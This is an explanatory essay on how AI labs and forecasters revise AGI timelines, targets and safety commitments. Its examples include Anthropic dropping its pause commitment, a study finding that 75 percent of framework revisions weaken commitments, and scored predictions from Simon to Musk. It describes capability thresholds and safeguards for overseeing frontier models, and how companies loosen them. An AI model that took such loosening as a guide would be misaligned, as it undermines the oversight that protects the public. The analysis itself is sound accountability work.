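# How AI organizations revise missions, deadlines and safety commitments when their forecasts fail

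## Forecasts, targets, commitments and missions

Since the 1950s, organizations that build artificial intelligence have publicly predicted when machines would match people, set targets for what they would build by a given year, and stated their missions. In the 2020s, some also began to promise not to build or release certain systems until they were safe. Organizations have since changed many of these statements. The early laboratories usually did so after progress was slower than their founders had predicted. Several of today's companies have had the opposite problem, with AI improving faster than their safety plans allowed for.

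Whether such a change is a broken promise or an honest correction depends in large part on what kind of statement the organization made. Most of these statements are not promises, although people call nearly all of them that in everyday speech.

### Four kinds of statement

A forecast states what someone expects to happen, with a date or a probability. A target is a result that an organization says it is trying to reach by a date. A commitment is a promise about the organization's own conduct that it invites others to rely on. A mission is the organization's stated purpose, which it uses to justify its targets and commitments.

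Business statisticians have long complained that managers confuse forecasts with targets. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a section of an OTexts forecasting textbook, distinguishes forecasting, which is predicting the future as accurately as possible, from goals, which are what you would like to have happen. It adds that organizations too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic.

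Forecasts, targets, commitments and missions are easiest to tell apart when all four are about the same thing, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the year 2030. AGI here means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though organizations define it differently.

| Kind | A sentence about AGI and 2030 | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "There is a 70 percent chance that someone will build AGI by the end of 2030." | 2031 begins and nobody has built it. Even then the forecaster allowed for a 30 percent chance of this, so one miss is weak evidence of bad judgement. |
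| Target | "We aim to build AGI by the end of 2030." | The company has not built it by then, whatever anyone else has done. |
| Commitment | "If we build AGI by the end of 2030, we will not release it until outside auditors approve its safeguards." | The company releases it without the approval. |
| Mission | "We exist to make sure that AGI, whether it comes before 2030 or after, benefits everyone." | No single event. Critics have to argue that the company has stopped serving the purpose. |

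Suppose a rival builds AGI in 2029 and the company still hasn't by the end of 2030. The forecast was correct, but the company missed its target. Its commitment to an audit before release never applied, and whether it fulfilled its mission is debatable. Now suppose the company builds AGI in 2028 and releases it the next morning without an audit. It has met its target two years early but broken its commitment.

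Some statements are hard to classify as either forecasts or targets. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, which is plainly a forecast. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is harder to classify. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), a reprint of an Engadget story, quotes him from a livestream in October 2025 as saying "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The word "plausible" suggests a forecast, but Altman also called these objectives the core thrust of the company's research, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced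 that the company had reached its "goal" by its own measurements. This ambiguity lets a speaker take credit if the prediction comes true and treat it as only a guess if it doesn't.

In the same document, OpenAI commits to responding appropriately if going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, "including by slowing or stopping" work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. This is a promise about conduct, but a breach would be hard to prove because OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable.

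Some companies now distinguish their targets from their commitments themselves. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the post that introduced it, Anthropic (2026) says that, "rather than being hard commitments", these are public goals that it will openly grade itself on. A company that misses such a goal embarrasses itself but does not break a commitment.

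### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models of their day. They make their most detailed commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link levels of AI ability to safeguards. These levels are called capability thresholds, and when a model reaches one, the company has to strengthen its protections or make a decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. OpenAI has two tiers of threshold, "High", which requires safeguards before a model's release, and "Critical", which requires them while the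 model is still in development.

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that helped invent the idea. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks began as voluntary, and many of their measures still are, but California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Under the same law, in force since January 2026, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within thirty days (Zhu, *Silent Revision*, 2026).

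### The forecasts underneath a promise

Anthropic describes the principle behind its framework as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company must have stricter safeguards. This kind of promise has no date, which suits a company that does not know when the danger will come, but a bad forecast can still undermine it.

Suppose a company promises not to train any model above some capability threshold until it has a particular safeguard. If the company could cross the threshold before the safeguard is ready, it has to wait; otherwise, the promise requires little beyond building the safeguard. Whoever signs the promise is guessing how long the wait will be and whether the company can withstand it. This guess combines four forecasts, which companies seldom write into the promise.

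A safety commitment can depend on a forecast of when a capability will arrive. In 2023 Anthropic defined the safeguards for nearby capability levels in some detail and left those for later levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. By February 2026, the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the later thresholds within two years, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, saw no plausible way to have the expected protections ready by then without a pause that might last years or another measure that would slow the company just as much.

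A second forecast concerns how fast safety science, including the science of measurement, will mature. A threshold is only useful if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle the question, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are in.

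Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy its framework and that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, at least on paper. Governments did less than Anthropic had hoped. California, New York and the European Union began to require published frameworks, but Anthropic said safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level in the United States, where the mood had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

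The last forecast is about money. Safeguards cost money to build and run, and a company that holds back a model until a safeguard is ready goes without the income from that model. Anthropic reports that it met its existing standard at reasonable cost and warns that this may not hold for the higher ones. It cites a report in which the research organization RAND judged the strictest level of security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. The need for money also affects how an organization is structured, which is an issue in OpenAI's changes of mission.

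### Too late and too early

For example, a hypothetical company expects a dangerous capability in five years and the matching safeguard in three. It believes it has two years to spare, so it promises not to build the capability without the safeguard.

If the capability takes ten years to arrive, the company does not have to break its promise. But it has paid for a safeguard against a danger that has not appeared, and maintaining it may slow products and occupy staff who would rather do other work. Managers who never made the promise start to question why the safeguard is needed. This kind of forecasting error affects targets more directly, because a laboratory that told its funders to expect results in five years has to explain the delay in the sixth.

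If the capability comes within reach after one year, the company faces an unplanned two-year wait. It can stop, break the promise or, less visibly, decide that the model has not really crossed the threshold. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to reach that sort of conclusion, but says he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

Safety research that arrives later than forecast does the same damage as capabilities that arrive earlier, because only the gap between the two matters. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume" progress in alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities. When a company has promised to wait for safety research to catch up, the harm from waiting depends on how badly it misjudged rivals and governments. A company that expected its competitors to stop too loses ground every month that it keeps its promise and they continue.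 If a company is too pessimistic about its competitors, it makes a weaker promise than it could have kept, and hardly anyone notices because it never has to break that promise.

### Kinds of revision

A revision is any change to a forecast, target, commitment or mission, whether or not the organization announces it. The main kinds are these:

- Moving a date: the prediction or target survives with a different year in it, sometimes an earlier one.
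- Narrowing a goal: the organization carries on, but with a smaller problem than the one it set out to solve.
- Redefining a milestone: the name of the achievement stays and the test for it changes. Google DeepMind once illustrated a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research with the figure "2x"; Zhu found that a later version had dropped the number.
- Replacing a mission: the organization rewrites its stated purpose, as OpenAI has done.
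- Withdrawing a safety promise: the company stops offering it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause.
- Tightening a safety promise: the company adds safeguards or slows its own work, usually because its models have turned out more capable or less manageable than it expected.

When AI companies revise their safety frameworks, they loosen commitments much more often than they tighten them. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies, commitment by commitment, and found 306 existing commitments that had changed in substance. In 230 of them, or 75 percent, the company had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, but two other models that recoded a sample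 found the same tendency.

### The problem of cause

A revision that follows a failed forecast may often be a response to the failure, but it can also have other causes. A company that is losing customers to a rival has a reason to drop a costly promise even if all its forecasts came true. So does one that needs to reassure investors or faces a new government impatient with safety rules. An organization also has some interest in which explanation people believe, because saying it learned something sounds better than saying the promise cost too much.

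The explanations for Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause are compatible, and all may be sincere, but they differ on the main cause. In its announcement, Anthropic blames ambiguous thresholds, an anti-regulatory climate and requirements that it could not meet alone. The first two are forecasts that failed. In the current version of the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a developer that stops while others carry on loses its influence and the least careful developers set the pace. Karnofsky, who says openly that he wants as much risk reduction as possible "per unit of business pain", puts design flaws first. He denies that a sudden realization about regulation prompted the revision, since he thinks that news was already old.

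It is useful to check whether the organization foresaw the pressure when it made the promise. Anthropic evidently foresaw competition. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the earlier policy contained an escape clause, a term that lets the promiser depart from a commitment under stated conditions. The clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Competition itself can therefore hardly have been the surprise, though its strength may have been. Economists use the term time inconsistency for cases where a promise that was best to make is no longer best to keep once it falls due, even though nothing surprising has happened.

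Outsiders often lack the evidence to run such checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scored the companies' policies, warns that without change logs or stated reasons an observer can hardly tell adaptation from weakening, and that a company may change its public text while its internal practice stays the same or even improves. Even when companies published some account of their changes, Zhu found that it failed to identify 64 percent of the material ones. The figure falls to 30 percent if mentioning the general class of commitment counts as identifying a change. By the stricter count, companies left 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings unidentified. Either embarrassment or employees' preference for writing about new measures they like could explain the difference, and Zhu declines to infer intent.

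## How to tell that a forecast has failed

Before attributing a revision to a failed forecast, one has to show that the forecast failed. This requires a date, a defined event, a probability and someone to judge whether the event happened. Most public forecasts about AI lack at least one of these.

A forecaster who gives no date can always ask for more time, and if the event is vague, two honest people can look at the same machine and disagree about whether it has happened. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) contrasts a clearly defined prediction with a vague one. Armstrong and Sotala see no need to reword the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person) by 2029. But when another author predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, readers had to study that author's paper to work out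 what would count as one.

The probability the forecaster assigned determines how much a miss should count against them. The judge should preferably be someone who gains nothing from the answer.

### The predictions of 1957 to 1967

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell, his partner in building one of the first programs to prove mathematical theorems. The talk, published in 1958, made four predictions, which the blog Conversable Economist reproduces. All four were for "within the next ten years", so the deadline was 1967, or early 1968 counting from publication.

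| Prediction | What a judge has to decide | Result at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it | Very little, since chess has its own way of finding a champion | Failed. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. |
| A computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Which theorems are important, and how much human help to allow | Failed on any ordinary reading |
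| A computer will write music that critics agree has "considerable aesthetic value" | Which critics, and how many | Probably failed, but a lenient judge could pass it |
| Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative statements about such programs | What counts as a theory, and who does the counting | Failed. Most psychologists still did without computer programs. |

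The music prediction is the hardest to score because it is unclear how many judges had to approve. If one competent judge was enough, the prediction had nearly come true before Simon made it. He mentioned in the same talk that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that "a competent judge" found the result aesthetically interesting.

The theorem prediction has since come true many times. Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, reports that a research lead at OpenAI said the company's models have helped solve more than 100 mathematics problems that had been open for decades. Simon and Newell's forecast still failed, because it did not come true within the ten years they gave. The talk's most ambitious claim, that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind, could not fail because it had no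 deadline.

Simon's best-known forecast was that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a ..." People usually date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety research, traced it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 by the usual dating, and the forecast failed in either case.

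Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant a machine with general human ability. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work such as driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. This softens the claim only a little, because Simon wrote "any work", and comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people can keep jobs that machines are also able to do.

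Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, gave no exact date. "Within a generation, I am convinced," he wrote in 1967, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm." He added that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is twenty to thirty years, the deadline fell between 1987 and 1997. "Few" and "substantially" are open to some interpretation, but the forecast still failed, because the computers of 1997 could play chess but do little else that people would call thinking. The prediction looks much more accurate in 2026, but 59 years have passed since he made it, which is much longer than a generation.

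Some people noticed at the time that these forecasts had no dates. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, called Minsky's wagers "nice bets" but asked how long everyone would have to wait and whether he would live to see them settled.

The mathematician I. J. Good made the best-formed forecast of the period, with a date, an event and at least a rough probability. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he defined this as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The forecast failed when the century ended without such a machine, though a miss at slightly better than even odds doesn't reflect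 very badly on Good.

### How much hype there really was

Muehlhauser had often heard that AI has a history of over-hype and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic too, so he read the original texts. He concluded that the early hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate it.

The worst example is a 1970 *Life* magazine article in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article has other errors. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as fit to roam the moon for months when, according to one historian, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Muehlhauser can't rule out that Minsky misremembered his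 own views, but the forecast may have been Darrach's rather than Minsky's, in which case its failure doesn't count against Minsky.

Simon and Minsky were also not typical. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or close to machine intelligence, when computers would reach adult human level. Only 27 percent said within 20 years, while 32 percent said 20 to 50 years and 42 percent said more than 50. Nearly three quarters of them correctly expected that it would not happen before 1992. Most early papers in the field gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suggests that the sceptics may have had less reason to write one down.

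This affects how harshly to judge the optimists. Muehlhauser guesses that he could have shared their excitement if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks his views would probably have been closer to those of Pierce or Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". By the mid-1970s, when several governments had cut their funding, most researchers had come to hold a similar view.

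### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala analyzed AI forecasts statistically. They used a collection of 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had found in literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for AI of roughly human ability, and Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year.

Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Experts also disagreed with one another, often by fifty years. Among the 55 predictions where the researchers could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it, so the data did not support the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death.

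Armstrong and Sotala conclude that expertise does not visibly improve forecasts of when AI will arrive. They find this unsurprising, because experts do well at tasks where they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets no such feedback.

The study is good evidence of a habit, but weaker evidence about whether any particular forecast is wrong. If people keep saying "twenty years", some of them will eventually be right. The data also have limits. Armstrong used his own judgement to turn phrases such as "within thirty years" into dates, and he entered a collection of expert opinions as one prediction, at its median, so a survey of dozens of people could count no more than a single enthusiast. Muehlhauser found that a later version of the dataset was not very diverse, with about 70 percent of its 65 individual forecasts coming from the earliest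 AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews. The comparison with failed forecasts is also limited, because a forecast could only have failed by 2012 if it was old or gave a short horizon.

### What one miss proves

Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally. One gives an event a 90 percent chance of happening by the end of the year, and the other gives it 30 percent. The event does not happen by then.

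Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 90 percent chance, another gave it 30 percent, and it didn't happen. The first had left a 10 percent chance of that outcome, and the second had left 70 percent. If they deserved equal trust beforehand, the second now deserves seven times as much as the first.

That is a big shift from one event, but it does not refute the 90 percent forecast, since events with a 90 percent chance fail to happen one time in ten. If the two forecasters give the same numbers for two more events and both happen, each event multiplies the bolder forecaster's odds by 3 (0.9 divided by 0.3). The odds then favor the bolder forecaster by 9 to 7.

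It takes many forecasts to show that someone's 90 percent probabilities are too high. Even a forecaster whose 90 percent probabilities are exactly right will miss three or more of ten independent forecasts about 7 percent of the time.

None of this can be applied to Simon's predictions without some guessing. If "will" meant certainty, he gave a miss no chance, so a miss drops his odds to zero permanently. He presumably didn't mean that, so readers have to supply a probability themselves.

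### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code." He added that in twelve months we "may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

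The deadline was September 2025 at the latest, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how likely he thought the prediction was. Fortune (2025) took him to mean "all the code produced", and its photo caption also presented his hedged twelve-month remark as a definite prediction. Earlier in the same conversation, he had given a probability for a different forecast. He was 70 or 80 percent confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or maybe four years, a period that ends in 2029.

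In September Amodei said that "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code came from its model Claude. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked about all the company's code, Amodei said this held on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research, a safety research group, disagreed in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which put the share at about 50 percent of merged lines, meaning code that engineers accept into a shared codebase, with 90 percent only on a minority of teams. Counting every useful script that someone ran once would bring the figure closer to 90.

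Redwood Research's scoring method was fair, but this was not a neutral audit, because it relied on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff, and the author had expected the forecast to fail. The author chose the reading most favourable to Amodei, that he meant only Anthropic, and took "three to six months" to imply about a 65 percent chance of success within six months and a 35 percent chance of a miss. The author estimated that the miss slightly more than doubled the odds in favour of a more sceptical forecast over Amodei's, a gain of a little over one "bit". In the example above, the odds moved by a factor of seven.

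Redwood Research also urged Anthropic to publish a properly measured number. Before it did, Boris Cherny, who leads work on the company's coding tool, gave another informal estimate in January 2026, putting the share of code written by AI across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic published its data in June in *When AI builds itself*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. The Decoder's article on the same report gave the figure as "over 90" percent in its headline and 80 percent of production code in its text. The higher figure includes scripts and experimental code.

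Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code failed at its deadline. After fourteen months, more than twice the longest wait he had allowed, AI was apparently still writing less than 90 percent of Anthropic's production code. The forecast looks worse if it covered the whole software industry, as many people understood it to. But AI went from writing almost none of Anthropic's production code to writing most of it in fifteen months, and anyone who thought the prediction wouldn't come true for a decade was much further off than Amodei.

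The significance of the 90 percent figure is also debatable. Amodei was answering a question about jobs, and the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to employment. Redwood Research guessed that reaching 90 percent would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code that isn't worth much. Anthropic has since reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but it is still unclear how much more they get done.

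### A target that OpenAI reported as met

The same tests are worth applying to a successful forecast, because successes attract less attention than failures. In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) set a target of having an AI research intern by September 2026. On September 6, 2026, it announced that it had one.

The date was clear and OpenAI met it. The event is more complicated, because the company described it differently each time:

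- In October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke of "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a large amount of computing power.
- In September 2026 OpenAI defined an intern as a system that works "under human direction" on well-defined research tasks, some of them big enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days.

Pachocki's description is about the effect on OpenAI's research, while the later one is about what the system can do. A system could pass the September test without speeding up research much, for instance if checking its work took as long as doing it. The new definition still required a real advance, since it involved tasks of a few days and Pachocki had said in the livestream that the models of the time could handle tasks of about five hours. But neither version specifies a success rate or the tasks it would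 apply to, so nobody outside OpenAI could have said in advance what would count as having an intern.

As evidence, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power by then, which could account for some of the rise.

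The most relevant figures, on finished tasks, are mixed. OpenAI graded the work with an AI classifier, and by that measure success rates generally rose from January to July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. Constantin reports that later in September the company said its models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. That is impressive, but the models still failed or needed help on most day-long tasks, and the definition calls for tasks of a few days. On whether research had actually sped up, OpenAI cited the "broader impression" of many of its staff and said the figures were consistent with it.

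A reasonable outsider would probably say OpenAI met the September definition, since "under human direction" allows for plenty of help. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI met the October definition without a measure of research progress. But OpenAI did not ask an outsider to judge. According to Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026), OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. OpenAI deserves some credit for naming a date in public and for publishing its figures, including some unflattering ones.

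OpenAI's account of what it had said also changed. In 2025 Altman warned that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, and on the livestream he recalled that OpenAI had set goals and "missed them miserably before". At a developer conference on September 29, 2026, he said the company had predicted it would reach the goal within twelve months.

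## Moving the date

The simplest way to revise a failed forecast is to keep the event and change the year. For example, someone who expected AGI in 2027 now expects it in 2030. This is an update if they explain what they have learned since they gave the old date. Without that explanation it is a postponement, and listeners have no reason to trust the new date more than the old one.

A later date doesn't prove that the forecaster made a mistake. A forecaster might give AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in each of 2029 and 2030, and 35 percent later or never. The median, the point by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in the middle of 2029. If 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI, the forecaster has to rescale the remaining probabilities to total 100 percent, which moves the median eighteen months later, to the end of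 2030. This happens even though the forecaster gave AGI only a 30 percent chance of arriving in those first two years. Someone who believes the chance is the same every year can keep saying "ten years away" indefinitely, though listeners may doubt the estimate after a few decades.

### Why people choose dates that are too early

People often believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The students who finished had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. Their average prediction if everything went as badly as it possibly could was 48.6 days, which was still too short. Four other students had not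 finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later.

A second study used ordinary tasks such as essays and bicycle repairs. Students expected to finish their academic projects in 5.8 days and took 10.7. They were 74 percent certain of meeting their predictions but met only 37 percent of them. However, most students with an external deadline met it, including many who missed the earlier date they had predicted.

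Buehler and colleagues then had students think aloud while predicting. About 74 percent of their thoughts were about the future, mostly their plans, and only 7 percent were about past experience. When students explained why earlier work had been late, they tended to blame outside, temporary causes specific to that project, so they learned little from the delay that they could apply to the next project. In a further experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect relevant past experience with their prediction.

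These results apply more directly to targets than to forecasts. OpenAI's research intern was its own project, whereas a forecast that somebody will build AGI is mostly about other people's work, and observers in the last of these experiments overestimated how long other students would take. A forecast by the head of a company trying to build AGI falls between the two. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. AI companies have many reasons to finish quickly, and few of them pay anyone for accurate predictions.

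### What experts say after a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts respond when their predictions fail. For almost twenty years he collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts, and he reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Participants rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, according to the online summary *21 Expert Political judgment*. These ratings let Tetlock compare the forecasts with what happened without relying on the experts' memories.

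Experts whose confident forecasts had failed seldom decided that their view of the world was wrong. Their defences included these three:

- "I was almost right." Some experts had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power. They were especially likely to think that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded.
- "Only the timing was off." The event is still coming, and the expert was merely early.
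- "The conditions were not met." The forecast said what would happen if something else happened first, and it never did.

Any of these arguments can be true. Herbert Simon's chess prediction was wrong only about the timing, though the ten-year limit was a large part of what he had predicted. Tetlock was suspicious of such arguments because experts who had been wrong found them more persuasive than experts who had been right did.

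When forecasters move the date of an AI forecast, they are using the timing defence: they claim that only the timing was wrong, and they give a new year. The revision is more credible if they also explain why the first date was wrong.

### Elon Musk's dates

Musk was giving dates for human-level or superhuman AI before he founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and has continued since:

- In July 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, which meant by mid-2025.
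- In May 2022 he wrote on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029.
- In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", according to Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. This meant the end of 2025. He added that AI's total computing would probably exceed that of all humans in five years.
- At some point before June 2026 he suggested that xAI might come close to AGI in 2026, as InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни появи ШІ сильнішого за людство* (2026) recalls. The same article reports him saying that AI could surpass humanity's combined intelligence in four to five years.
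- In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that this would take roughly five years, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026).
- On August 31, 2026, he wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.
- In September 2026 he said AI would outperform people in every field by the end of 2027 or, at the latest, 2028, as Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, reports.

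The April 2024 forecast failed on any ordinary reading. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized AI hype, writes that Musk then "quietly" pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. Marcus is not a neutral judge, since he has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and Musk answered neither offer.

Musk gives reasons for his new dates. In 2024 he pointed to software breakthroughs and said the computing hardware devoted to AI was growing at least tenfold a year. But he doesn't seem to have explained why, if that was true, AI failed to overtake people by the end of 2025. Without an explanation, listeners can't tell whether he is repeating the same error.

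His dates have moved in both directions, from 2025 to 2029, back to 2025, and then to 2027. Between his forecast of 2029 and his return to 2025, AI improved a great deal and Musk started a company that needed investors. Either could have made him more optimistic, and it isn't clear from his public statements which did. His forecast about all of humanity has kept receding, more like the old predictions that AI was always twenty years away. In April 2024 he put it five years off, and in July 2026 he still put it about five years off, though the wording had changed from computing to intelligence.

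The 2027 prediction is still open. By the end of 2026 it no longer looked eccentric, because a group with a much more careful method had arrived at a similar date.

### The medians behind "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues), a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI during 2027.

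The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year. Their medians were later, though many readers took 2027 to be their central estimate. The forecaster in the example at the start of this section also has a mode of 2027, but a median two years later because much of the probability is spread over the distant future. Kokotajlo's own median was 2027 when he began drafting the scenario in January 2024, but he had moved it to 2028 by publication. Eli Lifland, another of the five authors, had a median of 2031. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later set out these two authors' medians year by year.

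The project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Two of its other milestones come earlier. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI so capable that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

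| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo was persuaded by work on the gaps between benchmarks and real tasks. Lifland drew on the project's model but expected it to be missing something. |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland cited corrections to the model and signs that AI could slow programmers down. |
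| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Events were moving more slowly than in the scenario, and early results from a new model pointed to later dates. |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model was complete, with each author's own adjustments. |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (was late 2029) | Mid-2030 (was early 2032) | AI was improving at coding faster than expected. |
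| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new methods gave similar answers to the old one. |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | METR reported on the pace of progress at Anthropic. |

The medians moved later for nine months and then earlier for the next ten. The rows don't form a single series because the milestone changes twice, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier in April 2026. These shifts are small compared with the forecasters' earlier ones. Kokotajlo's 2018 forecasts implied a median of around 2070.

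Some of the stated reasons are specific enough to check. In April 2026 the project relied heavily on METR's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. The project's earlier estimate was that this length doubled every 5.5 months. After new measurements, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An outsider can't do much to check that reason.

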